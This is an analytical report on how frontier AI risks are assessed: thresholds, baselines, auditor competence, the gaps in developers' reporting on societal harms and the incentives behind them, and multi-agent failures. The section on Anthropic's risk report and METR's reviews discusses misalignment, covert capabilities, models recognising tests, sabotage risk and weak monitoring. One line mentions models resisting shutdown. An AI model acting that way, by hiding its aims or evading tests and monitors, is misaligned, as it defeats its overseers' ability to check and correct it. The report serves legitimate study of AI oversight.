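Older safety-critical industries set numerical limits on the risk they will accept. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. Between those figures, operators must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

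Frontier AI developers usually set capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. A company might promise extra safeguards once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. That threshold doesn't account for how many novices would try, what else they would need or how much damage they could do. Two models with this ability would both cross it, even if one company sold its model only to vetted laboratories and the other let anyone download it.

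One practical reason to base thresholds on capabilities is that there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Ziosi and colleagues accept that better risk models could make these thresholds more useful. But they think the approach would still suit some harms poorly, because a performance test may reveal nothing about a threat to fundamental rights.

Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines. Suppose criminals would carry out 10 serious cyberattacks a year without AI, 14 with a company's previous model, and 15 with either its new model or a rival's model that is already on sale. The new model then increases attacks by 50% compared with a world without AI, by 7% compared with the company's previous model, and not at all compared with the rival's. All three figures are correct,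 and the company can choose which one to use.

A moving baseline can also hide a steady rise in risk. If each new model may add 10% to the risk of the one before, ten releases in a row can pass while the risk grows to 2.6 times its original level. European transport regulation is stricter. It requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art, so the permitted risk cannot rise gradually.

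Caputo and colleagues propose risk tiers to connect capabilities more closely to harm. A company would estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm, put the system in a tier such as "acceptable" or "dangerous", and apply the safeguards it had assigned to that tier in advance. In one example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. If safeguards could not reduce the risk to an acceptable tier, the company should not deploy the system.

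Some harms are too uncertain for such estimates. For these, Caputo and colleagues would have assessors describe harmful scenarios, with the highest tier reached if a scenario occurs in full and a lower tier if only part of it does. They would use capabilities alone only if scenarios also failed. Numerical estimates work fairly well for cybersecurity because incident reports provide a baseline and minor AI-assisted attacks will probably come before major ones. Damage to fundamental rights or to the information people rely on is much harder to quantify.

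Risk tiers would give companies a common format, but someone still has to choose the limits. Caputo and colleagues observe that without regulation, the companies make that political choice themselves. Each company considers its own systems, while the public bears the risk from every company's systems. If ten companies each accepted an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about 9.6%.

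Company frameworks are now common, but their limits differ. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, and found that most risk management was still voluntary. A company that writes its own limits can also revise them. Anthropic's August report, for example, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such revisions may improve the thresholds, but they make successive reports harder to compare.

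### Assessor competence

ISO/IEC 42006 covers firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors need to know. It doesn't establish who is competent to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, or to judge a developer's argument that a model is safe. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several levels of certificate. They also propose a non-profit body that would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

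The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit can give. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the highest level that audits reach today. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

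These levels are a proposal, and some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more auditing. The levels would still help readers tell a brief review of documents from a deep inspection. At present, developers negotiate access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

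### One rating, two explanations

Anthropic's August report also assessed the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The company rated this risk "low" for the models it had on 15 July, up from "very low" in February.

Anthropic's argument consists of eight claims about the models and their safeguards. For example, Anthropic thinks the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all their behaviour. It expects safeguards to prevent most of the harm from misalignment that appears only in some situations. It acknowledges that it may be wrong about some of this, partly because models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

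Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to alignment training, which is meant to give a model the aims its developers intend. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

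Two assessors can agree on a risk for reasons that matter a great deal later. Suppose one trusts a model's training and safeguards, while the other trusts mainly its lack of ability. The figures here are invented:

| | Chance the model is misaligned | Chance a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe | Chance the safeguards fail | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor | 2% | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
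| Second assessor | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |

If the next model is more capable and both assessors put the second figure at 50%, the first assessor would still estimate the overall risk at 0.1%, but the second would now estimate it at 5%. Anthropic's actual argument is less one-sided than the first assessor's, since it also relies on limits to the models' capabilities. But the company and its reviewers could both rate the risk from today's models as "low" and still disagree about the next ones.

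An acceptance criterion could require AI companies to state what "low" risk means. Without a definition, one reader might take it to mean a 1% chance of catastrophe and another a one in 10,000 chance. So Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" could be trivial or very serious, and there is no outside limit to determine whether the company should respond.

There is also no agreed minimum for how well a method must detect danger. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and safe models pass a test 95% of the time. A pass lowers the assessor's estimate only to about 8.6% if dangerous models pass 80% of the time, but to about 1.2% if they pass 10% of the time. A company can truthfully report a pass in either case, so readers need to know how often the test would miss a dangerous model.

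There is also no rule on who has to prove what. Nobody had specified whether a developer must show that a risk is low or whether a rating that is probably right is enough, so METR could agree with the conclusion and still find the evidence inadequate. Aircraft manufacturers have to show that a plane is safe before it carries passengers. If AI developers had the same duty, a reviewer's finding that the evidence was far from adequate could delay a release even if the reviewer's best guess was that the risk was low.

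Rules on access would affect how much weight the review deserves. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's checks. Examples in the internal version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

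METR had reached similar conclusions earlier in the year. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from one model was very low, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident, but found several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research. Anthropic had cited a small survey about use of the model and counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence persuaded it that the risk was very low.

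Greater access didn't remove the disagreement. Anthropic shared extensive confidential data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public could not weigh those interpretations.

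These reviews show that an expert reviewer can accept a company's rating but reject the company's argument for it, without either of them breaking an agreed rule. The reviews all come from one assessor and concern one company, Anthropic, so they are not evidence that it assesses risks worse than its rivals, some of which may have given outsiders less to criticise.

### Coverage of risks to society

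Most of the general documents mention society. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to consider consequences for societies as well as individuals and groups, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on doing so. NIST's framework includes mapping effects on communities and society, and the joint statement calls for attention to the effects of widespread AI adoption. None of them sets a common measure or limit for such effects.

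Even the list of risks is politically disputed. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to revise its framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This change would give organisations less prompting to look for some societal harms, though they could still do so.

Frontier AI assessments focus on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's August report covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, but not mass job displacement. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI. This would widen the usual scope, though each audit would still cover only one company.

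| Layer | Agreement in late 2026 | Force | Coverage of societal-level risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Broad on basic terms, but with two definitions of risk | Voluntary | Partial; "systemic risk" has several meanings |
| Process | Broad on the order of work, weaker on scope and consultation | Mostly voluntary; certification is available for ISO/IEC 42001 | Documents mention society but give little detail on method |
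| Measurement | Partial for dangerous capabilities, weak on baselines and on how much a test may miss | Developers largely choose their own tests | Very little |
| Acceptance criteria | Very little; developers set different thresholds | Mostly companies' own commitments | No common limits |
| Assessor competence | Requirements for certifiers of management systems, but no established accreditation for frontier AI auditors | Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 42006 if they seek accreditation under it | No agreed qualifications |

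## Which risks to society go unassessed, and why?

AI developers publish little about their models' effects on privacy, the environment and the people who label their data. Their safety frameworks also leave out slow harms such as rising inequality. Developers often have little to gain from studying these risks, and nobody has a reliable method for assessing some of the risks. A fine or a subsidy could change developers' incentives, but it would not by itself supply a method.

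### What developers and outsiders report

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured how often, and in how much detail, developers report on social impacts. Between July and October 2025 they gathered the reports released with 186 foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build products. They added 248 sources published after a model's release, such as academic papers and public leaderboards, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They also interviewed ten people: five from companies, two from non-profits, two from universities and one from a civil society group.

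The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven dimensions. A report got 0 if it contained nothing on the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand how the developer got the result. The supermarket's supplier would score 1 if it wrote only "we test for fairness", 2 if it reported the six-point difference between paired CVs, and 3 if it also described the 500 pairs and the limits of the test. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

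Developers scored 0.77 on average and third parties 2.64. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because developers scored 0 for every dimension they left out, while third-party studies were scored only on the dimensions they covered. Release reports omitted a given dimension about two-thirds of the time. The published figures imply that they averaged about 1.7 on the dimensions they did cover, which is still well below 2.64.

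| Dimension | Release reports with any information | Third-party entries |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Data and content moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

Each third-party entry is one source's result for one model on one dimension, so a study of 20 models can produce 20 entries. Half of the entries concern sensitive content. None concern the workers who label data and filter out disturbing material, and only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned these workers. The figure for environmental costs overstates how much developers assessed them, since a developer could score 1 just by naming the chips it used.

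Google's release reports had the highest average, at 1.30, while OpenAI's averaged 0.74, Anthropic's 0.51 and xAI's 0. None of the 186 reports stated that the developer had not tested for something. When a report doesn't mention privacy, readers therefore can't tell whether the developer found no problem, found one and didn't disclose it, or never tested for it.

Reporting on the environment and on bias has declined. The average environmental score fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. Some of the fall could come from new developers entering the market, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its early language models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest. The decline in bias reporting was uneven, and the average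 recovered somewhat in the last quarter studied.

The scores measure reporting, and a developer may run tests that it never publishes. They also don't measure the quality of the tests, so a supplier that described a useless test in full would score 3. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations with bodies such as METR because these cover other subjects, such as biological weapons. A low score therefore does not mean that a developer neglects safety in general.

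The study also covers only what people can examine in a model before it becomes part of a product. It leaves out effects on inequality, trust, employment and the concentration of authority, which depend on how people use the model. These risks are the most similar to the harm from the shared CV software that shuts the same people out of five supermarkets. The study is good evidence that developers report little even on the easier questions, but it does not show how often anyone assesses the harder ones.

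### What experts worry about

Nobody can assess every risk, so leaving one unassessed matters more if it is large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks. The study, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

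For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something less tangible, such as democracy. An expert who gave 20 points to this level was estimating a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2030. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and again assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

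For a scenario without new safeguards, the experts gave the highest average severity ratings to dangerous capabilities (such as deception or weapons design), competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. These five averages ranged from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

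These percentages are probably less reliable than the broad ranking. Specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with a good track record do. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, which they may worry about more than others do, and just 34 claimed expertise on environmental harm. The $100 billion threshold for financial loss is also fairly low for the word "catastrophic", since it is about 0.1% of the world's annual economic output.

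Even so, the experts chose some harms to society almost as often as weapons. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to choose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, 24% the centralisation of power, and 22% disinformation. The same share chose the loss of a shared sense of reality, which could happen if AI gives each person information that fits what they already believe.

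The survey also asked how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it, both on a scale from 1 to 5. For nearly all the risks, AI users and other affected people had a median vulnerability rating of 4 or 5. Affected people who do not use the systems typically got only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose models got 4 or 5 for responsibility but usually 3 or 4 for vulnerability. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also got 4 or 5 for responsibility. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, calls this a "responsibility gap".

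Such a mismatch is normal in other industries. Passengers are more vulnerable to a plane crash than the manufacturer's shareholders, but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing one. Saeri and colleagues note that aviation handles this with mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, whereas the equivalents for AI are new or missing. The ratings show that experts expect the most from organisations that would suffer less than the public if they failed to manage these risks, but they do not prove that developers neglect them.

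### What the companies' frameworks track

A developer's safety framework lists the risks that can change its plans for a model. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked four: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; model autonomy; and persuasion. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

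OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may reduce harm, but none is a threshold for release. In a tracked category, by contrast, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" level. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over the framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories and others voicing concerns.

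OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". Slow harms to society tend to fail this test. Suppose general-purpose models gradually made it harder for people with gaps in their CVs to find work anywhere. This is plausible and could be severe. But it would be hard to measure before release, employers turned such people away before AI, and the harm would take years to build up. It might be reversible, though probably not for someone who had been out of work for a decade.

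These criteria are defensible, because a company cannot base a release decision on something it cannot measure, and a slow harm leaves governments time to respond. However, governments will respond in time only if somebody is watching for the harm, and the criteria give OpenAI no reason to do so.

By contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). This level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The level remained in the next version, which the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates to April 2026.

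Two leading companies therefore made opposite choices about much the same risk within six months of each other. This suggests that whether a company tracks persuasion depends at least partly on its priorities, and not only on whether tests exist. But the new category is narrow. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse, so it concerns people who set out to manipulate others. It would not obviously include a model that nudged millions of users towards the same opinions without anyone intending it.

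The table compares both frameworks with the survey. The second column gives the experts' estimates on the assumption that governments and companies make practical efforts to reduce the risk.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with practical efforts | OpenAI's tracked categories (April 2025) | Google DeepMind's framework (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | Partly | Partly |
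| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | Yes | Yes |
| Environmental harm | 12% | No | No |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | No | No |
| Centralisation of power | 11% | No | No |
| Competition between developers | 7% | No | No |

The experts thought five risks would still have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe after practical efforts to reduce them, and three of the five appear in neither framework. Anthropic's August risk report has a similar gap on jobs. The companies could reply that their frameworks are for dangers that a model's abilities create, and that no test of a model would reveal its effect on unemployment. That is a fair defence of the frameworks, but it means these risks have to be assessed somewhere else.

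AI companies do study some risks to society. Google DeepMind (2026) published a study in which it randomly assigned people to talk to an AI model or to a comparison group without AI, then measured changes in their attitudes and behaviour. OpenAI investigates influence operations that use its products. Such research can be valuable, but the company chooses the topic and the timing, and does not promise to delay a model because of the results. Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory".

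Recent changes at OpenAI have mostly concerned other risks. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework after a model called Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. The following month, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold, and linked to the April 2025 framework as the one it was applying. In November it brought in four outside organisations to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These assessors have unusual access, but they examine how the models behave and how OpenAI controls them, not what happens to the labour market.

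### Why a developer might not look

A company that cares only about its own costs and benefits will assess a risk if

sH + B + qF > C + L

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | The harm, to everyone, that the assessment would avoid |
| s | The share of that harm that the developer would have borne itself |
| B | Other private benefits, such as a better product or more sales |
| qF | The expected penalty for not assessing: the chance of a penalty (q) times its size (F) |
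| C | The cost of the assessment, including any delay |
| L | The legal or reputational cost of what the assessment might find |

Suppose an assessment has a one in ten chance of finding a flaw that would do $500 million of damage, and the developer would fix any flaw it found. H is then $50 million. If the developer would bear only 2% of the damage, through lost customers and legal claims, the assessment would save it an expected $1 million. The other 98% of the harm is an externality. If the assessment costs $2 million and the other terms are zero, the developer would lose $1 million by doing it, so it skips the assessment, although society as a whole would gain $48 million. The developer would have to bear at least 4% of the harm for the assessment to pay for itself.

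Fear of the results can stop a developer from doing an otherwise worthwhile assessment. If the developer's share were 6%, the assessment would save it $3 million and cost $2 million. But if the developer also expected to lose $1.5 million from bad publicity about the findings, it would be better off skipping the assessment. The same fear can lead a developer that does the assessment to keep the results to itself.

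The interviews by Reuel and colleagues fit most of these terms. One company employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The first two are private benefits (B) and the third is the expected penalty (qF). An employee of another company said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that, to avoid looking bad, companies reported nothing, which is L. A third said that designing new evaluation frameworks was extremely time-consuming, and someone at a non-profit pointed to a lack of researchers. Both are part of C.

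The inequality also helps explain why developers report most often on sensitive content. An academic told the researchers that businesses worry about toxic output because it harms their reputation, to which bias and unequal performance are less closely tied. If a chatbot insults a customer, the customer can post a screenshot, and the company that deployed the chatbot will complain to the developer. But few speakers of a minority language will find out if the same model gives them slightly worse answers. The developer bears more of the harm from the insult, so s is higher for that risk.

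Political pressure can change companies' incentives within a few years. A company employee said that bias was "something we downplay" because of the political climate. The risk may not have changed, but the company had more to lose by publishing results about it.

For some risks, s could even be negative. One example is the centralisation of power, which the surveyed experts ranked among the most severe risks. If a developer found that its own success was concentrating too much power, it would have to recommend that it sell less or share what it had. Avoiding the harm would cost the company money, so it has a reason not to study the question, even if the study is cheap.

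Competition discourages developers from assessing risks, especially when their rivals don't have to do the same. Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer who slows down to invest in safety bears the whole competitive disadvantage, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a thorough study would take two months. A developer that did one alone would fall two months behind its rivals, but if every developer had to do one, they would all be delayed equally and keep their relative positions.

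Companies sometimes spend a great deal on reducing risks. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. The monitoring was a response to cyber risk, where an attack has identifiable victims who may be able to trace it to the model. A job applicant who is denied an interview would find it much harder to trace that decision to a general-purpose model that a supplier adapted and a supermarket then configured.

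The inequality leaves out the many people at AI companies who care about society and will push for an assessment that does not pay. Companies also rarely know H or s in advance, since one purpose of the assessment is to find out how large the harm might be. Ten interviews, mostly with people in the United States whom the researchers found through their own contacts, can illustrate these motives but not show how common they are.

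In the data from Reuel and colleagues, non-profit developers and companies both averaged 0.56 in their release reports, so profit probably doesn't fully explain the gaps in reporting. Non-profits did better on environmental costs (1.33 against 0.59) but worse on unequal performance across groups (0.25 against 0.70). The comparison is rough because the sample included only 12 non-profit models, but it suggests that organisations without shareholders may also skip assessments if they can't afford them. One interviewee thought that non-profits evaluated less widely for this reason.

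### Harms that build up across developers

Even if every developer assessed its own systems carefully, some risks would go unnoticed. Suppose ten developers each have a 0.3% chance per year of causing the same serious harm, such as a long payment system outage, and a regulator allows each developer a risk of up to 1%. All ten assess their systems accurately and pass. If the risks are independent, the chance of the harm happening at least once in a year is 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3%. That is three times the limit for each developer, and over ten years the chance rises to about 26%.

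None of the ten assessments contains a mistake, but nobody was responsible for calculating the combined risk. Keeping it below 1% would mean limiting each developer to about 0.1%, and every limit would have to fall again when an eleventh developer entered the market. No developer can work out its own share without knowing how many others there are and how risky their systems are.

The risks may not be independent. If all ten developers relied on the same faulty component, their systems might all fail on the same day. In the extreme case, where the systems always fail together, the chance of at least one failure would be only 0.3% a year, but after a failure there would be no working system to switch to. An assessor who looks at one developer cannot tell whether the risks are independent or shared, because that developer's risk is 0.3% either way.

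Some harms never appear as a failure at any one company. For example, five supermarket chains that use the same hiring software might all reject the same applicants. Combining the chains' assessments would not reveal this, so someone would have to collect new data from all five. No single chain has much reason to pay for that, and its competitors might refuse to share their records.

Developers also have less incentive to assess harms that accumulate from several sources. If a harm has ten contributors, one developer's assessment can remove only about a tenth of it, so H is smaller for each developer. Victims will find it harder to prove who caused their loss, so s falls too.

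### What evaluators gain

Independent evaluators, who do not sell the systems they test, fill some of these gaps. Reuel and colleagues found that third parties produced the most thorough work on bias, unequal performance and sensitive content. But evaluators also need funding, access and attention, and these needs can draw them towards some risks and away from others.

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an undated essay from around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that evaluators have reason to look for dramatic capabilities. Journalists and social media users are interested in frightening things that a new model can do, but much less in how often it does them, so a behaviour that appears in 1% of tests makes almost as good a headline as one that appears in 50%.

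Developers can also benefit from alarming results. A finding that a model could help hackers is a warning, but also evidence that the model is good at programming. Leicht notes that developers can promote such findings through the access they give evaluators and the results they feature when they release a model. Dramatic findings about capabilities can therefore increase B in the inequality, whereas a finding that a model makes hiring less fair has no such advertising value.

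According to Leicht, many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations. Opponents can then accuse the campaigners of creating work for their allies, even if the evaluations are sound. Leicht suggests separating the organisations that do evaluations from those that argue about when to require evaluations.

The essay offers arguments and examples rather than data, and it mainly contrasts what models can do with what they tend to do. Extending its argument to societal risks is a plausible inference. For example, a study of hiring across many employers might take five years and find that AI made a small difference. That finding would be hard to publicise, and the models studied would be obsolete by then.

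The counts of third-party work support only part of this account. If evaluators mainly chose dramatic risks, we would not expect 465 entries on bias and 386 on unequal performance. Convenience may matter as much, since sensitive content has well-known benchmarks that a researcher can run on many models at once. One interviewee also said that people understood how to measure sensitive content better than the other categories. Evaluators also concentrate on popular models, especially the leading American and Chinese ones, so people who use less prominent models have much less independent evidence about them.

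### No reward, no method or no access

Past assessments can help show why a risk now goes unassessed. Several developers reported their models' environmental impacts in detail in 2022, but most have since stopped or cut back. They had at least a workable method, so a lack of methods can't explain the decline. Reuel and colleagues attribute it to changed incentives. Better measurement would still help, since some computing providers won't say where their data centres are.

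Even people with no product to sell leave out some risks. In *ASTRA*, Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026), most of them from Ashoka University, proposed a framework for assessing AI risks in India. They excluded cognitive atrophy (the loss of mental skills that people stop using), labour market disruption and digital addiction. They called such risks "ill-defined" and systemic, though they thought some were among the most serious threats from AI.

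Their test for including a risk was whether a new version of the AI system could conceivably reduce it. By this test, an assessment should cover the employment-gap flaw in the CV software, because the supplier could retrain the software. It should leave out the effect of five employers using the same software, since that would remain however good the next version was. The test gives engineers a list of problems they can fix, but if every framework used it, none would cover the risks that depend on how many people use a system.

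Data and moderation labour is harder to classify. Reuel and colleagues say that developers report little about it because reliable methods are lacking. But they also list several existing guidelines for fair treatment of these workers, and a developer doesn't need new methods to publish their pay and hours. Third parties can't report these facts because only the developer and its contractors have them. Lack of access therefore seems as important here as lack of method.

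| Risk | Can anyone assess it now? | Most likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use and emissions | Yes, if developers disclose the data | Little reward, and fear of bad publicity |
| Conditions of data workers | Largely, if developers disclose the data | Little reward, and no access for outsiders |
| Leaks of personal data by a model | Partly | Methods are still unreliable |
| Deliberate manipulation | Partly, in experiments with people | Companies disagree about its priority |
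| The same people losing out at many employers | Only with records from many employers | No one organisation is responsible or has access |
| Loss of mental skills | Not in any agreed way | No settled definition or method |
| Centralisation of power | Not in any agreed way | No settled method, and developers may lose from the answer |

These classifications are judgements, and the causes affect one another. For example, a method may be missing because nobody would profit from inventing it. Suppose a good test of how AI affects people's mental skills would cost $5 million to develop and be worth $1 million to each of ten developers. The test would be worth $10 million to them together, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $4 million, while the other nine could use the published test for free. Each developer could then truthfully say that it does not assess the risk because no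 good test exists.

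## Can risks to society be measured well enough to standardise?

Researchers can already measure some risks to society well enough for a standard, such as the effect of a political conversation with a chatbot. Other harms, such as lost jobs, are easy to count but hard to attribute to AI. There is no agreed way to measure the centralisation of power. How well assessors can measure a risk depends largely on whether they can compare people, firms or places that are alike except for their use of AI.

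### Why testing one model is not enough

A test of one model leaves out most of what causes harm to society. The CV software would do less harm if recruiters reread some of the rejected CVs, and more if every supermarket chain bought it, but its test scores would be the same in both cases.

Experiments with AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with little supervision, show that other AI systems matter too. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated four settings in which people share something scarce: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for adding code to a shared project. They wrote 77 scenarios in which users' requests conflicted and ran them on up to five leading models. In one version, a single agent served all the users. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another.

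Separate agents did worse on average than a single agent in all four settings. In the computing budget setting, four to 16 researchers each wanted a set of jobs done overnight, and the budget could not cover them all. A single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, but teams running the same model achieved 30%. Larger teams also had a higher share of idle agents. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents did something in teams of four, but only 10% in teams of 16. Each request was within the models' abilities, so a test with one agent and one user could easily have missed the problem.

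Changes to the set-up made a large difference to success rates. In the group orders, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the agent placing the order often did so before reading the message. The researchers reran the failed Opus 5 cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, and 73% succeeded, compared with 46% in a rerun without the rule. At the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from about 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. A standard test would therefore have to specify how many agents take part, what each one knows and how they communicate.

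These were simulations, and the researchers designed the requests to conflict. The results are good evidence that competent agents can fail as a group, but not of how often this happens in real clinics. Few outsiders have the resources to repeat the work, since running every version of 74 of the scenarios once takes about 370 hours.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which testing agents one at a time would have been misleading. Each group of nine agents had eight jobs to complete, and each agent chose where to send its request. In 24 groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in another 24 they saw different ones, but the full set of prompts was the same in both conditions. With a model called Sol, the agents sent 160 of 216 requests to one resource when they shared a number, and 158 when they did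 not. Yet nine of the groups with different numbers completed all eight jobs, and none of the groups with a shared number did. The agents' average behaviour was almost the same in both conditions, so it could not explain this difference.

### Starting from the harm

Sociotechnical assessment covers the people, organisations and rules around an AI system as well as its software. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech research centre at Columbia University, argues that most AI risk management works in the wrong direction, because assessors start with something a model can do and ask what harm might follow. It proposes that they start with the harm, map everything that contributes to it, and then decide where to intervene and who is best placed to do it.

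The essay compares this to Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. The authorities concentrated on the broken levees and built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But weak public services and crumbling infrastructure, which better levees did not fix, had also contributed to the deaths. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) similarly asks policymakers to consider bureaucracy, human labour, social conventions and power.

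The essay's AI example is sexual images that people make or share without the consent of the person shown. A model developer can test whether its model produces such images. But companies that compile training data can also remove real ones before any developer uses them, payment firms can refuse to serve websites that sell them, and search engines can stop listing them. Charities that work with victims are often better than engineers at deciding which images to remove. A test of the model alone would not show what these other organisations can do.

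A map of this kind shows where to act but not how large the risk is. Two teams could also draw different maps of the same harm, because each has to decide where the system ends. The essay recommends that companies using AI assess only the harms from their own uses, and that policymakers map the wider system. Harms across many companies would then go unassessed if policymakers did not do this mapping.

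### From a map to an estimate

Assessors turn a map into a risk model by estimating the likelihood or size of each step and combining the estimates. Covert political persuasion by a chatbot, for example, might involve four steps: a company changes the chatbot's instructions, users raise subjects that let it argue, the arguments change their minds, and the change lasts until they vote. Even without estimates, the map shows where a safeguard could interrupt the process and which steps nobody has studied.

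*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. One problem it lists is that assessors can model only some of the ways harm could happen, so their total may be a lower bound on the risk, which is a poor basis for calling a system safe.

It is also hard to combine the probabilities of steps that depend on one another. Suppose a cyberattack has three steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The attack succeeds 12.5% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. Most current risk models assume independence, yet an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Modelling every connection soon becomes impractical, since five quantities form ten pairs and ten form 45.

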